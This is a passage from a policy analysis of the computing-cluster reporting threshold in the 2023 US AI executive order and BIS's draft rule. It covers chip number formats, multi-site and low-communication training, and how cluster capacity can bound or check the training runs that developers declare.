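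Google sells its chips in fixed groups called pods. A pod of 9,216 TPU7x chips has about 43 exaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, so it takes three pods to reach the definition's computing threshold. A single group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips reaches it with 121 exaFLOP/s at 4-bit precision.

In their main example, Patel and Nishball calculated that 100,000 H100s would have 99 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit, which is 1% below the threshold, and 198 in 8-bit, which is almost double it. When they published this in June 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI, and Meta were all racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. The choice of format therefore mattered most for the first large clusters that the duty might have covered.

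The most natural reading of "theoretical maximum" is the speed in the fastest format that developers use for training, which for the H100 is 8-bit. On that reading, the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster had to report it. But an owner who preferred not to report could reasonably have pointed out that 16-bit was the usual format for training and that the order didn't specify a format.

The choice of rating also affected which foreign customers' training runs cloud providers would report. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the definition. A run of that size on 90,000 H100s would have counted under the 8-bit rating but not under the 16-bit one.

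Newer chips make the problem worse. The 6,144 GB300s in Beam's main training stage had about a seventh of the threshold capacity in 16-bit, but 92 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit, just below the threshold. The roughly 10,500 chips in the later stage would have had about 158 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit. By that rating, Reflection AI would have had to report them if they were all on one network in one data centre. The trade associations' worry about start-ups is therefore more serious under the 4-bit rating than under the 16-bit one. Reflection AI could have replied that Nvidia promotes the GB300's 4-bit speed mainly for running finished models.

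BIS's draft specified how to treat sparsity, which changes the H100's rated speed by a factor of two, but not which number format to use. The choice of format also changes the H100's rated speed by a factor of two, and Rubin's by a factor of almost nine. BIS could easily have named a format. Epoch AI's database of clusters, for example, uses the highest dense speed among the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats. A similar rule would have put the 100,000 H100s clearly over the threshold and left Reflection AI's chips well under it, but it would undercount clusters if developers moved most of their training to 4-bit.

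American export controls on chips account for number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 then scores the same in 16-bit and 8-bit, because in 8-bit it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This works less well for Rubin, which scores more than twice as high in 8-bit or 4-bit as in 16-bit. Still, if a rule used each chip's best score and set the threshold at the equivalent of 101,000 H100s, about 11,400 Rubins would reach it. That seems a sensible middle figure between 25,000 and 2,900.

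### How quickly the threshold aged

When Biden signed the order in October 2023, probably no cluster in the world met the definition. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of about 20,000 A100s, which had a peak of 6.28 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit according to Patel and Nishball, or about a sixteenth of the threshold. At the end of 2024 the leading cluster still had only about 100,000 H100s, judging by Epoch AI's statement that 1,000 H100s were 1% of its size. By March 2025 the leading cluster had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Its peak in 16-bit was almost twice the threshold even if every chip was only as fast as an H100.

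In June 2024 Patel and Nishball were tracking more than 15 data centre projects that would each have room for about 155 megawatts of AI hardware and networking. That is enough for 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit with H100s, and much more with newer chips. These projects give a rough count for 2026, since most of the sites should be running by now if their owners kept roughly to schedule.

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to fill about 60 clusters of exactly the threshold size. They must have had fewer qualifying clusters than that, because some sites are several times larger than the threshold and others are too small to count. But the estimate excludes chips that companies use for advertising, search or other cloud customers, and everything installed in 2026. A few dozen sites worldwide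 therefore seems a reasonable guess at 16-bit precision, though the number could eventually run into the hundreds at 4-bit.

A qualifying cluster also needs less electrical power than before. A cluster of H100s needs about 150 megawatts to reach the threshold in 16-bit. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which would deliver 160 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit, 700 in 8-bit and 1,400 in 4-bit. At the same ratio of speed to power, a cluster would reach the threshold with about 63 megawatts in 16-bit, 14 in 8-bit and 7 in 4-bit, and in 4-bit it would need only forty racks. By comparison, El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory when Patel and Nishball were writing, needs about 30 megawatts.

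Nvidia is also working with a company called Noetra on a Japanese national site with 27,500 Rubin chips. It will have about 110 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, just over the threshold, but more than 960 at 4-bit. It would have been the most powerful site in the world two years ago.

The leading sites have moved much further ahead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a site with a tenth of the leader's capacity is about two years behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second, 200 times the threshold, using two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power.

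The order directed Commerce to update the threshold regularly. Raising it in step with the largest clusters would keep the list short and spare smaller owners the paperwork, but it would also remove clusters that could still train the same models as before. For example, if the threshold had doubled every seven months from the end of 2024, a site with 200,000 H100s would have dropped off the list by the spring of 2026, even if its capacity were measured by the 8-bit rating. A fixed cluster threshold is more useful for checking claims about a fixed model threshold such as 10^26 operations, even though the list grows every year.

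### California's version and lower thresholds

The California legislature used almost the same definition in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The networking speed was again over 100 Gbit/s and the capacity at least 10^20 operations per second. The bill covered clusters that "can be used for training artificial intelligence", which made it clear that a capable cluster counted whatever its owner planned to do with it. It also left out the single-data-centre condition. However, the legislators didn't mention number formats or sparsity, so an owner of 100,000 H100s still couldn't have told whether the bill applied.

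SB 1047 also attached a different duty to the definition, which was to check the identity and purpose of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator of a qualifying cluster would not have had to report its location or capacity to the state. A developer that used its whole cluster itself would have had no customers to check, so this part of the bill would have produced no information about its machines.

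Some later proposals would cover far smaller clusters. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement with a threshold equivalent to 16 H100s. Two ordinary servers hold that many chips and can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second, roughly a six-thousandth of the threshold in Biden's order. The draft would bring such clusters into monitored facilities. The low threshold makes some sense for an agreement meant to stop dangerous training everywhere, because a developer might otherwise spread the work across many small, unmonitored sites.

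The same threshold would be too low for a reporting duty. University departments, hospitals and many ordinary companies would have to report, and BIS would have to sort through their reports to find the few clusters large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take 16 H100s about 200 years at 16-bit precision, even at full speed.

A threshold of around 1,000 H100s, which Epoch AI uses for recent entries in its database, would be a more practical way to cover more clusters. It is about a hundredth of the order's threshold in 16-bit, and a cluster of that size would draw about 1.5 megawatts. The government would learn about clusters well before they grew large enough to train the biggest models, and owners would find it harder to avoid reporting by dividing their chips into several clusters just below the threshold. Many more owners would have to report than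 the 15 at most that BIS expected in 2024, but each report could be very short if it contained only an address, the number and type of chips, and the speed of the network. BIS could then calculate the capacity in whichever number format it chose, so owners wouldn't have to.

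## How does the definition treat a training run spread over several sites?

A developer can also train one model in two places at once. The definition in the Biden administration's order covered only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so chips in different data centres were not counted together. BIS left those words out of its 2024 proposed rule without explaining why. The rule's legal text still required "data center networking" of more than 300 Gbit/s, but set no condition on where the machines were located.

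### One campus or two distant sites

Neither text defined "data center", so it was unclear whether a campus of several buildings counted as one. Suppose a company had put up three buildings side by side, each with half the threshold capacity. If the campus counted as one data centre, the company would have had to report a cluster of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second under the order. If each building counted as its own data centre, all three clusters would have been below the threshold and the company would have had nothing to report.

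Industry usage doesn't settle the question. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report describes a training run "distributed across multiple datacenters", while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the same run as using several nearby buildings. If each building counts as a data centre, as Google's usage suggests, the order split campuses into separate clusters. The proposed rule would have avoided this problem, because fast cables between neighbouring buildings count as data centre networking on almost any reading.

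Distant sites are harder for the definition to cover. A developer might have two sites 800 km apart, connected by fast fibre, each with a capacity of 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second (about 61,000 H100s at 16-bit precision). Each site is 40% below the threshold, so the order does not require the developer to report either. Yet at 35% utilisation, the two together could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four weeks, half the time one site would need.

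Under the proposed rule, the pair has a combined 1.2 × 10^20 and is arguably one reportable cluster. The fibre would easily meet the speed threshold, since Epoch AI's figures give 800 Gbit/s for a single optical channel and 64 channels for one pair of fibres. The developer could still argue that "data center networking" means the network inside a data centre, not a line between cities. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) similarly distinguishes the networks within each of its sites from the "AI WAN" (wide-area network) that joins them.

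BIS could have replied that it had removed the co-location condition and wrote only "networking" in the explanatory part of its Federal Register notice. That argument is decent but not conclusive, because BIS might have removed the condition just to deal with campuses. Adding "at one or more locations" would have made the wider meaning clear.

However, the wider meaning could make a cloud company's whole fleet count as one cluster. Microsoft says its AI site in Atlanta connects to one in Wisconsin, to older AI supercomputers and to the rest of its global data centres. If all those links are fast enough, the word "transitively" makes all these sites a single cluster. BIS would then have had to ask for a breakdown to learn the capacity of any particular site.

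The order's provision on foreign cloud customers had the same single-datacentre condition, so it also would not have covered a foreign company that rented both sites in the example for one very large run.

### What companies have said about multi-site training

Developers spread training over several sites mainly because enough electricity is hard to find in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* gives the example of five gigawatts, which is easier to find across several counties or states.

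Google has trained models across several sites for years. Its first *Gemini* paper described combining groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centres to train Gemini Ultra. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said the company had trained Gemini across multiple sites and multiple clusters within them, according to *Multicluster training*, a collection of public statements on the subject. For Gemini 2.5, Google used groups of 8,960 chips.

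In April 2026, Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that Google could now join more than a million TPUs "in a single training cluster", just after saying that it had scaled training "beyond a single cluster". Google's engineers evidently use "cluster" in more than one sense. Gupta and Mugazambi didn't say how many sites the TPUs would occupy. A million TPU 8t chips would have 126 times the threshold capacity at 4-bit precision.

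OpenAI needed more computing power for GPT-4.5 than any one of its clusters could provide, so it "had to go to multicluster training", its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*. In those remarks, he doesn't say how far apart the clusters were. An OpenAI paper on power supply, also quoted in *Multicluster training*, mentions jobs that span several data centres on the same electricity grid.

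Microsoft has made the most explicit claims about long distances. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes Alistair Speirs, a general manager, describing "a network of sites supporting that one job". Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, has said that the network carries up to 400 terabits per second, more than 1,300 times the speed in BIS's draft. TechInformed reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's superintelligence team both use the network. But Microsoft's technical description doesn't name any model that either company trained across both sites, so it is better evidence that the network could support such training than that any has taken place.

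In May 2025 Nvidia also tried training a model with 340 billion parameters over a similar distance, between two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI.

The co-location condition would have hidden little about sites as large as Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the Atlanta site at about 3 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, assuming 30% utilisation. Its peak is therefore about 10^21, ten times the threshold, so its owner would have had to report it under either version. A government with both Microsoft sites on its list could add up their capacity, though it would still have to ask whether a fast link joined them. The condition hides more when the sites are medium-sized, like the two in the example, because neither is large enough to be reported on its own.

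### Why distance slows ordinary training

In ordinary training, separate sites have to exchange results after every step, as groups of chips within one cluster do. Distance adds a delay of about 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, but the bigger difficulty is the amount of data, which grows with the size of the model.

Epoch AI considered the extreme case of a future model with 72 trillion parameters, trained at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre, with a training step about every 5 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange between sites involves about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link of 6 million Gbit/s would carry that in 0.19 seconds, and the length of the fibre would add 0.024 seconds. Training would therefore take at most 5% longer than at one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

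That is affordable for a company spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, but it needs dedicated fibre. Over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, a single exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take eight days, and Epoch AI calculates that the full training run would take 5,000 years.

### Training with less communication

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to make the exchanges much less frequent. Their method, DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), adapts an older technique for training on data that has to stay on many people's phones or computers. Each site starts with the same model and trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often written H. It then works out how far its parameters have moved. If θ stands for the parameters, M for the number of sites and t for the current step, the average movement is:

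Δ = (1/M) × [sum over all sites of (θ at step t − H, minus that site's θ at step t)]

A second optimiser uses Δ and the direction of earlier updates to update the shared model, which works much better than averaging the sites' models. Every site then resumes training from the updated model. With H at 500, the sites send about a five-hundredth as much data as in ordinary training, and the original experiments found only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI.

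In that form, the sites still send the whole model at once and wait for each other. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends it in fragments while training continues. The newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), also lets a site carry on when another is slow or has failed. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

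*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

Links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s are far below both 100 and 300 Gbit/s, so neither version of the definition would have treated the four regions as one cluster. With everything else unchanged, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 80 times as much bandwidth, or roughly 170 to 420 Gbit/s, a range that includes BIS's figure of 300 Gbit/s. Whether the sites counted as one cluster could then depend on how often they exchanged updates, which engineers would normally decide based on speed and model quality.

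Those engineers have good reasons to use the method that are unrelated to reporting. Douillard and colleagues mainly wanted to stop broken chips from holding up a whole run. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, and found that eight loosely coupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without failed machines. The method can also combine old and new chips in one run.

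### How far these runs are from the frontier

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies are already training leading models across data centres by the ordinary method. The published runs that use low-communication methods are much smaller.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. One of them trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the top of that range. Google's largest published comparison by training compute seems to have used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22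 FLOP.

Training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, according to an earlier study that Epoch AI cites. Extrapolating from this, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one. INTELLECT-1's machines stopped for 7 minutes to exchange updates after every 38 minutes of work, so they spent about 16% of the time waiting.

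Google's newer results are better. With eight groups and no hardware failures, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and the two were almost equal on images. Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters and say the method compares better as models grow. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), published three months later, still treats the loss of quality when sites combine their updates as the method's central limitation. A large company with a few sites could probably accept a loss of this size, although a test at 9 billion parameters is weak evidence about a frontier model.

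The computing power used in internet runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, internet runs would pass the order's model threshold of 10^26 less than two years after the largest run on Epoch AI's list, and would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, by Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips to match the frontier this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

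### Counting an operator's whole capacity

The government could avoid the question of links by adding up an operator's AI computing power across all its sites. The developer in the example would then have 1.2 × 10^20 and would have to report, even if the link between its sites was slow. Nobody would need to decide what counts as a data centre, and the rule would still work if developers changed their training methods.

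More companies would have to report, but the number would be manageable. Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, and the five largest cloud and technology companies owned about 71% of that total. The remainder was enough for at most 45 other owners to reach the 16-bit threshold of 101,000 H100s each. The actual number must have been lower, because ownership is uneven and many of those owners aren't American. The number would be higher under a 4-bit rating and will have grown since. For comparison, BIS expected its own rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

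However, a single total would be much less useful than a list of clusters. Google's total would include chips used for search, advertising and cloud customers, and would be large enough for almost any training run that Google might claim or deny. A company with a few chips in each of thousands of shops or telephone exchanges might also pass the threshold without having anywhere suitable to train a large model.

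BIS would do better to use the total only to decide who has to report, and then ask those operators for a list of sites. It could leave sites with fewer than about 1,000 H100s out of both the total and the list. This would leave little room to avoid reporting, because an operator would need more than a hundred sites of that size to reach the threshold, and by Epoch AI's extrapolation, training across a hundred sites would take about two and a half times as much computation. The list should also include the speed of the links between sites, so that BIS could see which sites could easily share an ordinary training run.

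This would be more work than reporting a few very large clusters, especially for cloud companies with sites in many countries. They must already track their chips to run them and to account for them as assets, so most of the extra work would be combining the records and keeping the list current. The security risk would also grow, since one leaked report could reveal a company's entire AI infrastructure.

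Company-wide totals also wouldn't cover a run that many independent owners carry out together, as in the internet projects, because each owner might have only a few machines. BIS could address such runs through the duty to report models, which applied regardless of who owned the chips.

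## What can a cluster's capacity tell us about a training run?

A government that knows a cluster's peak capacity can work out the largest training run that the cluster could have completed in a given time:

training compute = peak capacity × utilisation × time

A cluster exactly at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second can perform at most 8.64 × 10^24 operations a day. At full speed, it would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation, which Patel and Nishball give as the upper end for very large models in 16-bit arithmetic, it would take about 29 days. In 90 days at 40%, it could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to train three models that each just passed the model threshold.

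Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* does the same calculation for a single chip. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed that an H100 would run at 40% of its 8-bit speed and found that 10^26 operations would take 34.7 million chip-hours, or about two weeks on 100,000 chips. He then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for the problems that always arise in a training run. With the same allowance for time, the run would take about three weeks.

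### What the formula assumes

A cluster's capacity can be compared with a training run's compute only if both use the same number format. The order didn't specify a format, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, so an owner could have reported 4-bit capacity for a cluster it used for 16-bit training.

Reflection AI's Beam model shows how large the resulting error can be. Its main training stage lasted 21.9 days, of which the cluster spent 20.2 on the run. In that time, after deducting the steps lost to failures, the run achieved about 14% of the chips' 16-bit peak, or about 2% of their 4-bit peak. An official who used the 4-bit capacity and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated the run at 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 20 times the true figure. Using the 16-bit capacity would have given about three times the true figure. When a developer mixes formats in one run, the safest upper limit is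 based on the fastest format it used.

The formula also assumes that the whole cluster can work on one job. Colossus 1, the SpaceX site that Anthropic now rents, has over 220,000 chips, but Tom's Hardware reports that its mix of chip designs made it unsuitable for training SpaceXAI's Grok models. In ordinary training, fast chips have to wait for slow ones. Tom's Hardware may overstate the problem. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing describes both Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, as sites for training Grok and serving its users. Perhaps Colossus 1 could handle smaller runs, but adding up the rated speeds of all its chips would still overestimate the largest run it could manage.

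It is also unclear which operations count. The order covers any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold (Federal Register, 2023), and doesn't mention work that the developer had to throw away. If that work counts, Beam's main stage took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations instead of 3.3 × 10^24. Such a difference could matter for a run just below 10^26, but the uncertainty about utilisation is much larger.

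### How much of peak do real runs achieve?

Patel and Nishball's figure of 40% fits their estimates for GPT-4. They estimate that OpenAI used 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 to 100 days on a cluster with a peak of 6.28 exaFLOP/s, which is 40–44% of what the cluster could have done at peak in that time. Clark mentions that Google claimed about 46% for its PaLM model. He uses 60% for the older A100 chips but calls that figure anecdotal.

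xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, did much worse, achieving about 11% across roughly 500,000 GPUs over several weeks, according to an internal memo described by The Information. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%. The Information also reported that researchers tend to train in bursts, using many chips for a while and then stopping to study the results and decide what to try next. The 11% is therefore probably an average over the whole fleet, including quiet periods, and a single well-run job on the same machines might have done considerably better.

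Companies are more likely to publish high utilisation figures than low ones, so the typical run may well be nearer to Beam's 14% than to PaLM's 46%. Some of the high figures are also wrong. Nvidia's researchers found that one of 54% was really 26%.

An official who wants to prove that a run was impossible should assume the cluster ran at 100% of its peak, since it cannot exceed that. For deciding whether to ask a developer some questions, 50% seems a sensible limit, because almost no credible figure is higher.

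The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10^26 operations.

| Peak capacity, operations per second | Equivalent in H100s, 16-bit | At full speed | At 40% | At 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 10,100 | 116 days | 289 days | 2.9 years |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,600 | 23 days | 58 days | 210 days |
| 10^20 (cluster threshold) | 101,100 | 12 days | 29 days | 105 days |
| 2 × 10^20 | 202,200 | 6 days | 14 days | 53 days |
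| 10^21 | 1.01 million | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | 11 days |

Nobody had to report a cluster half the size of the threshold, yet it could pass 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% utilization, a good deal less time than the GPT-4 run took. A developer willing to train for 90 days would need only about 32,500 H100s, less than a third of the threshold. So a developer missing from the list of cluster owners may still have a model large enough to report.

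The order would still have required that developer to report the model. But if the developer didn't, BIS would have had no hardware report to raise its suspicions.

### Declared runs that are too large for the hardware

Suppose a developer reports one cluster, with a capacity of 1.5 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, and declares that it trained a model there with 5 × 10^26 operations in 60 days. At full speed, the cluster could have done 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 60 days, so the developer would have needed 64% utilisation. This is possible in theory, but it is far higher than any utilisation Patel and Nishball describe.

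The number format is the easiest thing to check. If the developer trained in 8-bit on H100s, the relevant capacity is twice as high and the required utilisation falls to 32%, which is unremarkable. The developer may also have rented extra machines, in which case a cloud provider will have invoices for them, or someone may have miscounted the operations. If none of these explains the difference, BIS would have good reason to ask whether the developer has another cluster.

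If the developer had declared 9 × 10^26 operations, the run would have needed 116% of the cluster's peak. Better engineering couldn't explain that, but a faster number format or rented machines could.

This test needs the dates of the run. Without them, an official could use the whole period from when the cluster started working to when the developer released the model, but this gives a much looser limit, particularly if the cluster has been running for a year or two.

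A more basic weakness is that a developer hiding a cluster from the government will probably also understate the run it did there, so the two declarations will agree. The test mostly catches carelessness, such as when the team that reports on models doesn't know what the infrastructure team has told BIS.

A cluster's capacity is more useful when we know the size of the run from another source. Some developers publish a model's parameter and token counts, which are enough to estimate the run's size. Others tell customers or investors how much more computing power they used than in their previous run. A company can adjust what it tells BIS more easily than it can take back these public statements.

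### Declared runs below the model threshold

A regulator would more often face the opposite claim, that a developer with a lot of hardware has trained nothing above 10^26 operations. For example, a developer with a cluster capable of 2 × 10^20 operations per second might report that its largest run in the past half year took 9 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could have performed about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in that time. The declared run would account for 7% of that total and would have occupied the whole cluster for 13 days.

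An undeclared run of 3 × 10^26 operations would have taken another 43 days, leaving about four months for everything else. The cluster's capacity sets only an upper limit on how much training the developer did, so it can't show whether the undeclared run took place. Capacity alone is also consistent with no training at all, since the developer could have used the cluster to answer chatbot questions for the entire six months.

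A cluster's capacity can support a claim that a training run stayed under the threshold if the hardware was too slow to reach it in the time available. For a run lasting half a year, that would require fewer than about 6,400 H100s, assuming they ran at full speed in 16-bit. The same reasoning works for larger clusters over shorter periods. Reflection AI's 6,144 GB300s could have done at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit during the 21.9 days of Beam's main stage, even at full speed, so we can tell that this stage stayed well below 10^26 without trusting the company's logs.

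But the duty to report a cluster started at 10^20, and a cluster of that size can pass the model threshold in 12 days at full speed. BIS would therefore have collected capacity figures only from owners whose hardware was too fast for this kind of proof, except over very short periods. Smaller developers, whose figures could have provided that proof, didn't have to report.

This is another argument for a much lower threshold, such as 1,000 H100s. An owner of that many chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Its report would show that it hadn't trained a large model, provided that it hadn't rented machines or left another cluster unreported.

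### What developers do with the rest of their computing power

The available evidence suggests that developers don't normally spend most of their computing power on a few very large runs, so a declared run that took up 7% of a cluster wouldn't necessarily look odd.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models. Those final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went on activities such as running small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that the companies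 never released.

These shares leave out the cost of serving users. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on that in 2024, on top of about $5 billion for research and development. With serving costs included, final runs were about 7% of the total, the same share as in the example, and that 7% covered several models.

The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu knew how many operations most of the final runs took but not what they cost. They used the capacity formula to convert operations into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price, assuming utilisation of 15–35% for the main part of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, 10^26 operations on chips with an H100's 16-bit speed would cost between $120 million and $560 million. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training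 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

Denain and Wu also warn that a share of spending can differ from a share of operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is still the better measure to compare with the 7% in the example, because it tracks the hours the chips were occupied.

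The division also changes from year to year. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development and the rest to serve users, according to Epoch AI. Research and development took a larger share in 2024. If the developer with the 2 × 10^20 cluster also used half of it for research and development, and 9.6% of that half for final runs, all its final runs in six months would total about 6 × 10^25 operations. It could truthfully report that it had trained nothing above the model threshold, even though its cluster is twice the size of the cluster threshold.

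Officials also can't safely assume that a developer's final training runs grow with its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't separate training from research. It describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so even an accurate split for the half-year might not hold for any particular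 month.

Reinforcement learning makes the formula harder to apply. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which uses their arithmetic circuits less fully than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, and neither range is a measurement.

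Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with 60 days of ordinary training at 35% utilisation and 30 days of reinforcement learning at 5%. The total is about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, compared with 3.1 × 10^26 if the cluster had run at 40% throughout. Reinforcement learning takes a third of the time but contributes only 7% of the operations. The order didn't say whether to count the operations used to generate attempts, and a developer that left them out would get an even smaller total.

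All of this evidence comes from developers that mainly rent their computing power, including MiniMax and Z.ai. They sometimes have to disclose their total bills for it. No comparable breakdown exists for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

SpaceX's filing, for example, gives outsiders a deployed capacity of 1 gigawatt but no utilisation rate, as the newsletter The Innovation Attorney points out. The newsletter infers that much of this capacity must have been underused before Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to it. That's plausible, but SpaceX may instead have been using the chips and decided that renting them out was worth more.

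Other companies can also use some of the owner's capacity for training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its Composer model under an agreement from April 2026, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. An official who attributed that cluster's full capacity to SpaceXAI would have overestimated SpaceXAI's largest possible run.

A government also can't assume that computing outside final runs is harmless. Denain and Wu's remainder includes models that companies trained but never released, and the order's duty to report large models applied to those too. Developers decide for themselves where an experiment ends and a final run begins. A developer could treat the first few weeks of a long run as a test, continue training the resulting model and declare only the later operations.

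### What regular reports add

Repeated reports would show when capacity was added. An official could then calculate the most the cluster could have done in each period and add up the results, which would give a tighter upper limit.

Suppose a developer reports only once, at the end of the year, and gives a capacity of 2 × 10^20 operations per second. A declared run of 8 × 10^26 operations looks ordinary, since a cluster of that size could do 2.5 × 10^27 in a year at 40% of capacity. But suppose quarterly reports show that the cluster had only 0.5 × 10^20 until 1 October, and the developer released the model on 15 November. The cluster could have done about 4.7 × 10^26 operations from January until the expansion, and 3.1 × 10^26 from then until the release. The total is 7.8 × 10^26, slightly less than the declared run, even if the developer used the cluster for nothing else. The quarterly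 reports, unlike the annual one, would therefore give BIS a reason to ask about other machines.

Frequent reports matter more because companies can build large clusters quickly. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August the site had enough cooling for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to SemiAnalysis. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, that many would have exceeded the cluster threshold. SpaceX says Colossus 2 came online in 91 days, presumably counting from a date after the purchase.

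BIS's 2024 proposed rule would have required notices on 15 April and 15 July, which are also 91 days apart. If those notices had covered only existing clusters, a company could have had nothing to report in April and a finished site to report in July. With annual reports, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second that went into service three months after one report could do 9.5 × 10^26 operations at 40% of capacity before the next was due.

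The six-month forecast in BIS's draft would have helped with this. If the rule had been in force in 2025, xAI would have had to include its plans for Colossus 2 in the April notice, five weeks after buying the warehouse and about three months before the first racks arrived. BIS could also have compared planned hardware with planned training, because the order required developers to report both. It would have had an obvious reason to question a developer that expected to add 5 × 10^20 of capacity but planned no run above 10^26. The developer might well have had a good answer, such as needing the hardware to serve customers. According to Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, customers have consistently wanted more computing power than the company had.

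A developer can start and finish a large training run between reports without changing its cluster's capacity. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold could complete three runs of 10^26 operations in a quarter, and a cluster ten times larger could complete about 30. If the developer had used the machines to serve customers, it would have sent BIS the same capacity figures at the beginning and end of the quarter. BIS would have needed records of individual jobs to distinguish training from serving customers.

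## Which records would show what an own cluster was used for?

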